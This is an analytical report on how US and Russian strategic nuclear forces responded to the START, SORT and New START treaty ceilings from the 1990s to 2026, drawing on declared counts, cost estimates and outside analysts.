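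Levin and Kerrey concluded that Republicans distrusted Clinton and wanted to limit what he could do. If so, the floor had less to do with arms control than its supporters claimed, and they might have found another reason to block cuts without START II. The change of argument after the Duma's vote gives this some support. But Congress took the floor from START I and the condition for lifting it from START II. Without the two treaties, opponents of the cuts would have had to defend a number of their own.

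### What the extra forces cost

O'Neill estimated that keeping the START I force indefinitely would have cost the United States an average of $700 million a year more through 2008 than the START II plan, or about $7 billion over ten years.

| Item | Average yearly cost through 2008 |
|---|---|
| About 100 more Trident II missiles, at $40 million each | $400 million |
| Changes to four submarines so that they could carry them | $100 million |
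| Overhauls of the same submarines, including new reactor fuel | $70 million |
| Operating the four submarines and 50 Peacekeepers after their planned retirement dates | $130 million |

The first three items are all for the four oldest submarines and total $5.7 billion over the decade. The Arms Control Association reported that the Navy could save a similar amount, $5 billion to $6 billion, by retiring them, although its figure covered only the years through fiscal 2005.

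Congress kept the cost from growing that large. In 1999 the Senate voted to lower the minimum from 18 Trident submarines to 14, while the House wanted to keep all 18 unless certain conditions were met. By June 2000, Kerrey noted, the law allowed 14. The administration welcomed the change and said that 14 submarines could still support a force at START I's level. Legislators still insisted on the START I total, but they accepted cuts to the submarines, its most expensive part.

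The floor therefore cost the United States much less than $7 billion. Operating all four submarines and all 50 Peacekeepers cost about $300 million a year, and the Pentagon had not planned to retire the missiles until after 2003. The law may have cost nearly nothing in its first years, and at most a few hundred million dollars a year. Its larger effect was to prevent faster cuts. CBO estimated that retiring the Peacekeepers by January 2003, START II's original deadline, would have saved another $700 million in total.

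### Where SORT's numbers came from

George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 on cutting American nuclear forces without waiting for Russia. In a speech that May, he promised to ask his defence secretary for a review and then to pursue "the lowest possible numbers consistent with our national security". Kerrey read the passage to the Senate with approval, and pointed out that the law would prevent Bush, if elected, from keeping this promise. Kerrey also guessed that Republicans would accept lower numbers at once if Bush and his advisers proposed them, especially if Russia agreed to American missile defences in return.

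On 13 November 2001, Bush announced at the White House, with President Vladimir Putin beside him, that the United States would cut its operationally deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. He called this "a level fully consistent with American security". When reporters asked about a formal agreement, he said he and Putin had shaken hands, and he would be glad to "write it down on a piece of paper" if necessary. Putin said Russia would try to respond in kind.

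In the defence act that Bush signed at the end of December 2001, Congress repealed the floor on strategic forces, so he could cut them without waiting for START II to take effect. SORT, which he and Putin signed in May 2002, adopted the warhead range that Bush had announced six months earlier.

The Bush administration told the Senate that the treaty had not caused the American cuts. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld testified in July 2002 that the United States would have made them whatever Russia did with its own arsenal. He said the country was cutting because relations with Russia had changed and it no longer needed so many deployed weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Russians had wanted a legally binding document and Bush had agreed to one.

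Bush had chosen and announced the range, and obtained the legal freedom to carry it out, before Russia had promised anything binding. That order of events supports Rumsfeld, although he had a reason to play down the treaty, since he and other officials disliked long negotiations and wanted to keep the president's freedom to change American forces. Of the four treaties, SORT most clearly recorded a decision the United States had already made.

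Bush's range was less independent of arms control than the announcement suggests. The target for the third START treaty had been 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, and Bush's range was 300 lower at each end. But his count left out submarines in overhaul. Two such submarines, each with 24 missiles carrying five warheads, would account for 240 of the 300. Counted the older way, Bush's range was only slightly below the level that Clinton and Yeltsin discussed in 1997 and that the Joint Chiefs, by Levin's account, then considered safe. Bush's officials did their own review, and the similar result may just reflect a similar list of targets. It's also possible that years of preparing for a treaty had made this level acceptable to the officers who had to approve it.

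### The retirements after 2002

The United States kept retiring missiles after 2002, although neither START I nor SORT required further cuts in them. The Air Force began deactivating the Peacekeepers in October 2002, four months after Russia renounced START II, the only treaty that would have banned them. It finished in 2005, more than two years before START II's extended deadline. The Navy took the four oldest Trident submarines out of the nuclear force and converted them to carry conventional cruise missiles. The Air Force then deactivated 50 Minuteman IIIs.

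The Congressional Research Service (2009) counted 450 Minuteman IIIs and 14 Trident submarines with 24 missiles each, or 786 missiles in total. The 1997 floor had protected 982, so the United States gave up a fifth of its long-range missiles in about seven years.

START II still deserves some credit for which weapons were retired. The Pentagon first put the Peacekeepers and the four submarines on its retirement list to meet that treaty's limits. Without START II, it might have kept the Peacekeeper, its newest land-based missile, and retired older Minutemen. But by 2002 the plan no longer depended on the treaty, because cost and changed requirements were reason enough to carry it out. The Air Force also planned to keep some of the Peacekeeper's benefits by moving warheads from the retired missiles onto some of its Minutemen.

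## Which New START ceilings forced a change, 2011 to 2023

New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads probably made Russia take more than 200 warheads off missiles that stayed in service, although Russia was already below that ceiling when the treaty took effect. The ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers never affected Russia, but it led the United States to empty 50 silos. Together with the ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers, it also led the United States to close 56 submarine tubes. Most of the other launchers the two countries gave up were already out of use.

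### The first official count

The table shows how far each country was below each ceiling. A minus sign means the country was above it, which the treaty allowed until 5 February 2018.

| Ceiling | Country | 5 February 2011 | September 2016 | 5 February 2018 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 warheads | Russia | 13 | −246 | 106 | 1 |
| 1,550 warheads | United States | −250 | 183 | 200 | 130 |
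| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Russia | 179 | 192 | 173 | 160 |
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | United States | −182 | 19 | 48 | 41 |
| 800 launchers and bombers | Russia | −65 | −47 | 21 | 41 |
| 800 launchers and bombers | United States | −324 | −48 | 0 | 0 |

In the first count, Russia was under two of the three ceilings and the United States was over all three. Collina (2011) reported in *Russia Below Some New START Limits* that American critics cited this when they repeated their complaint that the treaty was one-sided.

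Russia's defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, had already made a similar claim in January 2011, though his aim was to reassure the upper house of parliament that the treaty would not force Russia to disarm. "The treaty doesn't constrain us in any way," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Federation Council Ratifies New START* (2011). He added that Russia would not reach the limits even after a decade of adding missiles.

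But the first count describes the forces on the day the treaty took effect, ten months after the presidents signed it. Russia probably had more warheads at signing. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate in May 2010 that Russia was above the warhead limit, and outside estimates agree with him. *Breaking Down the First New START Data Exchange* (Reif 2011) cites two estimates by Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, which put Russia at 1,741 warheads under New START's rules in late 2009 and 1,659 in March 2011. The 2011 estimate was 122 above the official count. If the 2009 estimate was too high by the same amount, Russia had about 1,620 warheads then, some 70 over the ceiling.

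Even so, the ceiling probably didn't cause the fall over those months. Russia had seven years to comply and was retiring old missiles anyway. By September 2011 its force was back above the limit, and Russia would have had little reason to allow that if it had just made cuts to comply.

### The ceiling on warheads

The two governments exchanged figures twice a year, and the State Department published the totals. The table gives a selection of them. "Deployed" means deployed missiles and bombers, and "launchers" means all launchers and bombers counted toward the ceiling of 800.

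| Date | Russia: warheads | Russia: deployed | Russia: launchers | U.S.: warheads | U.S.: deployed | U.S.: launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2011 | 1,537 | 521 | 865 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,124 |
| September 2011 | 1,566 | 516 | 871 | 1,790 | 822 | 1,043 |
| March 2012 | 1,492 | 494 | 881 | 1,737 | 812 | 1,040 |
| September 2012 | 1,499 | 491 | 884 | 1,722 | 806 | 1,034 |
| September 2016 | 1,796 | 508 | 847 | 1,367 | 681 | 848 |
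| March 2017 | 1,765 | 523 | 816 | 1,411 | 673 | 820 |
| September 2017 | 1,561 | 501 | 790 | 1,393 | 660 | 800 |
| 5 February 2018 | 1,444 | 527 | 779 | 1,350 | 652 | 800 |
| September 2021 | 1,458 | 527 | 742 | 1,389 | 665 | 800 |
| March 2022 | 1,474 | 526 | 761 | 1,515 | 686 | 800 |
| September 2022 | 1,549 | 540 | 759 | 1,420 | 659 | 800 |
| March 2023 | Not provided | Not provided | Not provided | 1,419 | 662 | 800 |

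The September 2011 figures come from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011), and later rows come from later releases in that series. CBRNE Central reprinted the September 2017 release. Arms Control Association (2018) gives both countries' figures for the February 2018 deadline, and TASS's *US had 1,419 deployed nuclear warheads in March* (2023) gives the last American count in the table.

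Small changes in these numbers mean little, because a submarine's missiles and warheads leave the count when it goes in for repairs. In December 2011 a Russian submarine, the Yekaterinburg, caught fire in port. It would typically have carried 16 missiles and 64 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Back Below Treaty's Warhead Limits* (2012). Its absence would explain 16 of the 22 missiles and bombers, and 64 of the 74 warheads, that left Russia's count between September 2011 and March 2012. In the first count, Russia was 13 warheads below the ceiling, far fewer than a single submarine could add or remove.

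The Russian count then rose from 1,480 warheads in March 2013 to 1,643 in September 2014, according to later U.S. State Department releases, and peaked at 1,796 in September 2016, 246 above the ceiling with 17 months left to comply. Between September 2012 and September 2016, the number of deployed missiles and bombers rose only from 491 to 508, but the average number of warheads on each rose from 3.1 to 3.5.

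The average rose because Russia was replacing old missiles with new ones that hold more warheads. The Yars, which replaced the single-warhead SS-25, can carry up to four. The Bulava missiles on the new Borei submarines can carry six each, compared with three or four for the missiles they were replacing.

Kristensen (2017), in *New START 2017*, called the rise a fluctuation caused by the arrival of new weapons, especially the Borei submarines, rather than the build-up that some American commentators saw. Some commentators also doubted that Russia meant to comply, but Kristensen thought it would have no trouble removing the 215 warheads by which it still exceeded the limit in March 2017. On 5 February 2018, the deadline, Russia declared 1,444 warheads, 352 fewer than at the peak.

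Retiring old weapons might have lowered the warhead count without a treaty, if the earlier rise was only a temporary overlap between old and new weapons, but it can explain only part of the fall because the number of deployed missiles and bombers went up by 19 over the same 17 months. Kristensen and Korda (2019), in a yearly survey of Russian forces, report that two old Delta III submarines left service in early 2018. Those two could carry 96 warheads, which leaves at least 256 to explain. The average load also fell from 3.5 to 2.7 warheads, although Russia was still replacing single-warhead missiles with the Yars, which should have raised it.

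The best explanation is that Russia took warheads off missiles it kept in service. Kristensen (2018) concluded this in *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* and said that Russia did so to meet the limit. Neither age nor cost explains the removal well, and the same is true of the warheads that the United States removed in the 1990s.

Russia publishes no breakdown of its forces, so which missiles lost warheads is uncertain. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the SS-18, the Yars and the Bulava did. Cutting the Bulava's load from six warheads to four would remove 96 warheads from the three Borei submarines then in service. The website Russia Matters also published an analysis predicting that the treaty might force the navy to deploy the Bulava with less than its full load.

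Kristensen and Korda estimated that in early 2019 Russia's land-based missiles could carry about 1,138 warheads and its submarine missiles more than 700. The treaty counted each of Russia's roughly 50 deployed bombers as one warhead, so a fully loaded force would have counted as nearly 1,900. One or two submarines are usually out of service, so a reasonable rough baseline is about 1,800, which is close to the September 2016 count. Against that baseline, the ceiling required a cut of about 250. This assumes that Russia would otherwise have kept its missiles fully loaded, as it apparently did in 2011. It might have chosen lighter loads for some of them anyway, to gain range or make room for decoys.

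When Russia was 16 warheads over New START's warhead limit in September 2011, Kristensen (2011) wrote in *New START Data* that there would be "no real constraint on the Russian force". By 2018 he thought the treaty "actually keeps a lid" on force levels. His change of mind makes the later judgement more credible, though he was also arguing for the treaty's extension at the time.

Kristensen and Korda concluded that Russia had come to rely more on stored warheads that it could load in a crisis, as the United States had done for decades. In 2011 Kristensen had thought Russia's missiles had no room for more warheads. The ceiling therefore lowered the number of warheads ready to launch, but it also left Russia with missiles that it could load with more warheads later.

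The limit of 1,550 warheads applied every day after the deadline, and Russia stayed below it, declaring 1,420 in September 2018 and 1,474 in March 2022. A single submarine returning from repairs could add 64 or more, so Russia needed to leave some room under the limit most of the time. Some of the gap may therefore have been a safety margin, so it does not show that Russia wanted no more warheads.

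By September 2022, Russia was only one warhead below the ceiling. In the previous six months it had added 14 missiles and bombers and 75 warheads, roughly what one submarine would contribute. It could then add warheads in one place only by removing them from another. Five months later it suspended the treaty and stopped providing figures.

The same ceiling required less of the United States. The American count fell by 407 warheads between February 2011 and September 2017, but about 95 of these were nominal warheads of bombers that left the count. About 100 came from the Minuteman III force, which fell from roughly 500 warheads to 399. In a 2010 review, the Pentagon had decided to leave one warhead on each of these missiles. Officials knew then that a treaty was coming, so it may have influenced their decision.

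Those two changes account for about 195 of the 250 warheads that the United States had to remove. The number of warheads on submarine missiles fell by far more than the remaining 55 or so, from about 1,150 in early 2011, by Kristensen's estimate, to 945 in the official data for September 2017. The United States was 200 warheads below the ceiling at the deadline, so this limit probably had little effect on its final number. Its count was later closer to the ceiling, at 1,515 warheads in March 2022.

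### The ceiling on deployed missiles and bombers

Russia stayed well below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and in 2011 most observers expected its total to fall much further. In The Moscow Times, Alexander Golts forecast about 390 by 2017. He started from 600 and assumed that Russia would retire about 40 old missiles a year and build only 10, for a net loss of 210 over seven years. Reif reported that Alexei Arbatov, a Russian scholar and former member of parliament, thought the total could drop to between 350 and 400 over the next decade. Kristensen suggested perhaps 400 by 2018.

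On 5 February 2018 Russia had 527 missiles and bombers, about 35 percent more than the 390 Golts had forecast. He expected Russia to lose 30 a year, or 210 over seven years, but it gained six from the official count of 521 a few weeks after his article. His forecast would have been further off if he hadn't started from too high a count, since subtracting 210 from 521 gives 311.

Golts was wrong about both production and retirements. Two months after his article, Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said Russia must double its production of ballistic missile systems from 2013. By early 2019 Russia had deployed 18 Yars missiles at one division, nearly all of another 54 at two more, and 10 in silos at a fourth. It also had three Borei submarines with a total of 48 missile tubes. That makes about 130 new launchers, compared with the 70 that Golts's rate would have produced in seven years, although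 a few of the 130 date from before 2011 and some may have arrived after February 2018.

If about 130 weapons were added and the total rose by six, then roughly 125 were removed, or 18 a year, less than half the 40 he expected. Russia was keeping its old missiles longer. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in early 2019 it still had about 46 SS-18s, 63 SS-25s and between 10 and 20 SS-19s.

Serdyukov was right that the ceiling of 700 did not force Russia to cut. Golts's error does not change this, because 527 is still far below the ceiling. Kristensen calculated in March 2017 that Russia could add 177 deployed missiles and bombers within the limit, but judged that its modernisation programme was incapable of adding that many.

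If Russia had fallen to 390 missiles and bombers and loaded them as it did in February 2011, it would have had about 1,150 warheads, 400 below the treaty's ceiling. Arbatov expected fewer, between 1,000 and 1,100. The warhead limit became tight because Russia kept more than 500 missiles and bombers and put more warheads on the new ones. Forecasters who extended the previous decade's decline did not foresee this.

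In 2010 General Chilton welcomed the limits because they would stop Russia from expanding its forces later, even where it was already below them. He was right about warheads, but the ceiling on missiles and bombers never constrained Russia because it did not build enough of them to reach it.

The limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers did require the United States to make changes. In 2010 the Pentagon planned to keep up to 420 Minuteman IIIs, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, a total of 720, and left the last 20 cuts for later. It later settled on 400 Minutemen, which brought the total to exactly 700, so planners were probably working towards the ceiling.

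The United States had also helped to choose the limit of 700. In July 2009 the two presidents had agreed only on a range of 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Kristensen reports that the American military insisted on a higher limit than Russia proposed. A limit of 500 would have required the United States to remove 382 of the 882 missiles and bombers in the first count, but Russia only 21 of its 521. At 700, the United States could keep all 14 submarines, most of its land-based missiles and as many bombers as it assigned to nuclear missions. American plans nearly fitted this limit, so the treaty probably forced less change than the first count suggests, when the United States was 182 missiles and bombers over.

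Some of that gap also consisted of aircraft that no longer had a nuclear role. A later fact sheet in the same series, the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012), lists 449 land-based missiles, 241 submarine missiles and 122 bombers as deployed in March 2012. The bombers included 36 retired B-52Gs. Six months later 30 were left, all stored in Arizona. Kristensen (2012) explains in *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* that the treaty allowed bombers to count as deployed only at certain bases, so the Air Force listed these as assigned to a base in North Dakota and visiting Arizona.

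By September 2017 the United States had 399 land-based missiles, 212 submarine missiles and 49 bombers deployed. The clearest effect of the ceiling was the drop of 50 in deployed land-based missiles. The Air Force took working Minutemen out of 50 silos, but it kept the missiles and maintained the silos so that it could put them back. This lowered the number of deployed missiles but gave up very little else, whereas a government trying to save money would have closed the silos.

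The timing also suggests that the deadline mattered. In November 2012, almost two years after the treaty took effect, Kristensen found that the United States had not begun to reduce its working force. *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (Kristensen 2018) reports that the Air Force converted its first B-52H bomber to conventional weapons in September 2015 and began emptying silos in 2016, and that the Navy closed its first submarine tubes after September 2016. Both services had finished by September 2017, five months before the deadline. If they had wanted to retire these weapons for their own reasons, they probably would not have waited five years to start and then finished within two.

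The ceiling stayed fairly tight for the United States afterwards. In March 2022 the country had 686 missiles and bombers deployed. That left room for 14 more, fewer than the 20 missiles a single submarine carries.

### The ceiling on launchers

Empty launchers counted under New START, as they had under START I, so the ceiling of 800 made both countries clear away old equipment.

Russia's first count of 865 launchers and bombers included 344 that were not deployed. Kristensen thought most of these were launchers for retired land-based missiles. The total rose to 884 in September 2012 as Russia added new launchers before destroying the old ones, then fell to 779 by the deadline. Between the first count and the deadline, Russia's undeployed launchers and bombers fell by 92 while its deployed ones rose by six. The ceiling may have led Russia to destroy old silos and tubes sooner, when it could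 otherwise have left them standing, but it did not reduce the force Russia could use. By September 2021 the total was 742, well below the limit.

The United States had to remove 324. Its total fell by 84 in the first 13 months, mostly through the removal of disused bombers from the count. The B-1 had lost its nuclear role years earlier but still counted until American officials showed Russian inspectors in March 2011 that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The table breaks down the remaining 240. Its final figures are for September 2020 and come from the Arms Control Association.

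| Type | March 2012 | September 2020 | Fall | What left the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 557 | 454 | 103 | 100 silos already empty, and apparently 3 test launchers |
| Submarine tubes | 336 | 280 | 56 | 4 tubes on each of 14 submarines |
| Bombers | 147 | 66 | 81 | 36 retired B-52Gs and 45 B-52Hs |
| Total | 1,040 | 800 | 240 | |

The 100 empty silos had held Peacekeepers and Minuteman IIIs that the Air Force had retired before the treaty. Adding the test launchers, the retired B-52Gs and the bombers removed in the first year brings the number of disused items to about 223. Roughly two-thirds of the American reduction in launchers therefore consisted of items already out of use. This supports much of Mike Albertson's description of the American cuts as bookkeeping.

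Other estimates of disused launchers may include some that were not in the first count. Reif's 2011 list has as many as 243, including 96 tubes on four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional missiles. The official breakdown for March 2012 left those tubes out, since it listed 336, exactly enough for the 14 submarines that still carried nuclear missiles. But the American total had fallen by only 84 since the first count, so the 96 tubes can't have been in that count either, unless other categories grew at the same time.

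That leaves 101 launchers and bombers that were not clearly out of use. Of the 45 B-52Hs, the Air Force converted 41 to carry only conventional weapons. This reduced the number of aircraft it could have armed with nuclear weapons in a crisis, but Kristensen found that about as many bombers had nuclear missions in 2018 as in 2011. In 2012 he had estimated that 44 B-52Hs had such missions, and the Air Force kept 46 for nuclear use.

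The 56 submarine tubes were a larger loss. They made up a sixth of all the tubes, and each could have held a Trident missile with several warheads. Without the treaty, the Navy would have had little reason to close four tubes on a submarine it was still sending to sea.

Russia disputed even these cuts. In February 2018 its Foreign Ministry accepted that the American figures met the limits, but complained that it could not confirm that the 56 tubes and 41 bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Counting them would have raised the American total to 897. New START's conversion rules were much less demanding than START I's, so the United States could leave most of each submarine and aircraft intact.

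The American launcher total was exactly 800 in September 2017 and still 800 in March 2023. Fifty of those launchers were emptied Minuteman silos, which the United States could have given up if it had wanted fewer launchers.

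## What happened to forces when no ceiling applied

Since 2002, there have been three periods when a limit on strategic forces was missing. START II never took effect, no treaty limited launchers between December 2009 and February 2011, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Neither the United States nor Russia began a rapid build-up in any of these periods. But Russia kept more than 200 land-based missiles that START II would have banned or cut to one warhead each, so that treaty's failure probably changed the kind of force Russia had. The ten months since New START expired are much weaker evidence, because most ways of adding warheads are slow and hard for outsiders to see.

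### The missiles START II would have banned

START II's collapse in June 2002 removed only one kind of limit, the ban on land-based missiles with more than one warhead. START I stayed in force until December 2009, and three weeks before renouncing START II, Russia had signed SORT, which set a range for the number of warheads at the end of 2012. If the ban mattered, its loss should have affected which missiles Russia kept more than how many it kept.

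The table uses the figures Russia declared under START I.

| Missile | Warheads counted on each | July 2002 | January 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 10 | 148 | 104 | −30% |
| SS-19 | 6 | 150 | 120 | −20% |
| SS-24 (on trains) | 10 | 36 | 0 | −100% |
| SS-25 | 1 | 345 | 180 | −48% |
| Topol-M | 1 | 30 | 65 | +117% |
| All land-based missiles | | 709 | 469 | −34% |

Russia's land-based missile force shrank by about a third even though no treaty in force required it, as the codification view predicts. Multiple-warhead missiles fell by 33 percent and single-warhead missiles by 35 percent, so the mix hardly changed. Multiple-warhead missiles carried 88 percent of the force's warheads in both July 2002 and January 2009. START II would have brought that share to zero by the end of 2007.

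Russia still retired some types of missile because of their age. It retired every SS-24, though it was free to keep them, but only a fifth of its SS-19s, whose service lives it could extend.

The missiles Russia kept in January 2009 counted as 1,760 warheads. START II would have let it keep up to 105 SS-19s with one warhead each, so compliance would have removed about 1,650 warheads. Russia could not have replaced many of them, because it was deploying fewer than six Topol-Ms a year. The estimate is also close to the difference of 1,955 warheads between Podvig's two forecasts for 2008, which he made before anyone knew the treaty would fail.

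Missile defence complicates this result. A missile with many warheads is a cheap way to overwhelm a defence, so Russia may have kept its SS-18s and SS-19s partly because the United States had left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Russia had tied START II to that treaty. If START II had survived, the 1972 treaty probably would have too, so the 1,650 warheads reflect the combined effect of losing both.

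The United States gave up the same kind of missile even though START II had collapsed. It had retired its Peacekeepers by 2005 and later reduced its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each.

The two countries probably behaved differently because they kept their warheads on different types of missile. A silo missile with ten warheads is a tempting target, since an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own. The United States could remove that target by retiring its Peacekeepers, which held only 500 of the 5,456 missile warheads (9 percent) in the force it planned after the cancellations of 1992. Submarines held almost two-thirds. Russia would have given up far more, because in July 2002 it had 56 percent of its missile warheads on types that START II would have banned.

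The American change is also partly reversible. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published as New START expired, reports that about half of the 400 deployed Minuteman missiles could carry three warheads again. Russia later built the multiple-warhead Yars, which START II would have banned. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that Russia had 892 warheads on its land-based missiles in January 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*.

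### The gap between START I and New START

START I expired on 5 December 2009, and New START took effect 14 months later. SORT was still in force but did not limit launchers. Kristensen compared a final START total of 630 Russian delivery vehicles in July 2009 with the 521 that Russia declared in February 2011, a fall of 109. He attributed the fall to the retirement of SS-18s, SS-19s, SS-25s and SS-N-18s, an old type of submarine missile.

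However, his starting figure is doubtful. The official START total for July 2009 was 811, because START I counted empty launchers. The figure of 630 is much closer to Podvig's estimate of 608 for the force in use, so it probably excludes most of the empty launchers. Comparing 811 with 521 would greatly exaggerate the decline. New START also had a broader count, which covered launchers and bombers with or without missiles, and Russia's total on that count was 865. This is 54 more than the final START total, although New START also counted some test launchers that START I left out.

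Even the fall from 630 to 521 may partly reflect a change in the counting rules, because START I counted missiles on submarines in for repairs and New START did not. The United States, for example, still had 14 submarines with 24 tubes each, or 336 tubes, but Kristensen found only 288 submarine missiles in the first New START count, 48 fewer, because two of the submarines were out of service.

Russia usually had one or two submarines in repair, most with 16 missiles. If the figure of 630 included those boats, the new rule would account for 16 to 32 of the 109. Kristensen estimated the Russian force at 534 and suggested that some submarines were not fully loaded when Russia made its declaration.

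That leaves a real fall of roughly 77 to 93 in 19 months, or 49 to 59 a year. By Podvig's count, Russia had lost 59 in the year before July 2009, while START I was still in force. Russia therefore seems to have retired missiles at about the same rate with and without a ceiling.

The gap between START I and New START is weak support for the codification view, because START I's ceiling had stopped constraining forces years earlier. It allowed 1,600 delivery vehicles, almost twice Russia's final count. When the treaty expired, Russia could legally build hundreds of missiles, but it had neither the factories nor the money to produce them. Russia and the United States also expected new limits soon, since they were negotiating New START for the first four months of the gap and had already signed it by the remaining ten.

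START I's ban on extra warheads for the Topol-M may have mattered more. The Yars, which Russia developed from the Topol-M, entered service only after START I expired, and Russia then bought it in larger numbers than the Topol-M. Russia designed and tested the Yars while START I was in force, so the treaty at most delayed its deployment. This fits the pattern of START II's failure, in which a missing limit affected the kind of missile Russia deployed more than the total.

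### How close Russia was to the limit when New START ended

Estimates are less certain for the years after Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The State Department's compliance report for 2024, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of that year and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times.

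The finding suggests Russia was still using 1,550 as a guide. It had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, and a government that did not care about the limit would have had little reason to stay so near it two years later. A small excess could also arise by accident, when a submarine returned from repairs. But American analysts had no inspectors in Russia and relied on satellites and other remote methods, which cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. Their estimate may have been close to the limit partly because they assumed Russia was aiming for it.

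SIPRI's estimates suggest a larger excess. Fakti.bg reports that they show Russia's deployed warheads rising from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, the highest since 2017. These figures include weapons stored at bomber bases, so they cannot be compared directly with New START's ceiling. The 2026 total appears to consist of 892 warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 for bombers. New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, and Russia has roughly 50, so the total under the treaty's rules would be about 1,650, some 100 above the ceiling.

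An error of that size is quite possible. In March 2011, when analysts had far more data, an outside estimate of Russian warheads was 122 higher than the official count. Even if the new estimate is right, Russia made the increase before New START expired, so it would not show what Russia did once the limits were gone. It would be evidence against the treaty's ability to restrain Russia after the suspension.

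The United States had more room under the limit. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian summary of an estimate by Kristensen and three colleagues, puts about 1,370 warheads on American missiles in February 2026, with some 1,930 more in reserve. Adding one warhead for each of about 50 bombers gives 1,420, almost exactly the last official count in March 2023. The United States was therefore about 130 warheads below the limit when it ended.

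### Putin's offer and the American response

On 22 September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but he offered no inspections or data exchanges. The arrangement could last longer if conditions were favourable, according to Kommersant's *Россия и США вышли на безлимит*, which also describes the American response. President Trump called the idea a good one in October, and in November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration was considering it. In January Trump said that if the treaty expired, it expired, and that the two sides could make a better one that included China.

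The United States never gave a formal answer, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. On the day the treaty expired, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not, and neither president had approved the idea. Trump wrote the same day that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, said that the United States could deploy warheads from its reserve if the president ordered it.

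Russia has had no legal ceiling since February 2026 but has claimed to follow a voluntary one. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, and that he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to do so.

In July, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov accused Washington of choosing an arms race, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). By 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, the two governments were holding no talks on the subject, and Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia was keeping its conditional moratorium. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the newspaper he had no information that the United States had exceeded the old limits.

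Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a joint "Declaration toward Peace", they said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that the declaration set no deadline or format for this dialogue and made no commitment to a new treaty.

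The leaders' own remarks were no more specific. Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). Putin spoke of their joint responsibility for international peace. Xi called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, as he had before while China was enlarging its arsenal.

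### What each side has done since February 2026

By December 2026 there was no public sign that either country had added warheads to its missiles because the treaty had ended, or that the United States had reopened submarine tubes or returned converted bombers to nuclear missions. The evidence is better for the American force than for the Russian one, because Congress debates and funds such changes in public.

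The United States has prepared for some of them. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the four closed tubes on each submarine, for work after 1 March 2026. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still counted 20 working tubes on each submarine in October 2026. She is a naval officer who wants more launch tubes, so she had good reason to mention any that had reopened. But she was writing about the next class of submarine and may have repeated the familiar number.

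The Air Force said in February that it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on Minuteman IIIs and restore nuclear equipment to the 30 B-52s that carry only conventional weapons. Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* reported no official decision to enlarge the force at that point. Congress had allowed the Air Force to convert the bombers back but had not required it to. The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to some B-52s would cost only $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*).

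The United States may still decide to expand its arsenal. In March 2026 the Trump administration announced a review of its nuclear programme, and a larger and more varied arsenal was one of the main subjects, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*. The newspaper was summarising a Foreign Affairs article by Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argued that the United States should first repair its delayed modernisation programmes. She put the United States and Russia at about 1,550 deployed warheads each, a figure too imprecise to show a small increase.

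For Russia there is little to go on except its own statements. SIPRI's latest estimate dates from the month before New START expired.

### How quickly either side could grow

The table gives the main options for adding warheads, from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Country | Option | Possible addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Load bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers | Up to 800 warheads | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |
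| United States | Add warheads to submarine missiles | 400–500 warheads in practice | Many months |
| United States | Add warheads to Minuteman IIIs | Up to 400 warheads | Longer than for submarines |
| United States | Refill 50 empty silos | 50 missiles | Probably several years |
| United States | Reopen submarine tubes | 56 missiles | Several months, possibly years |
| Russia | Load bombers | Hundreds of warheads | Relatively short |
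| Russia | Add warheads to land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | No estimate |
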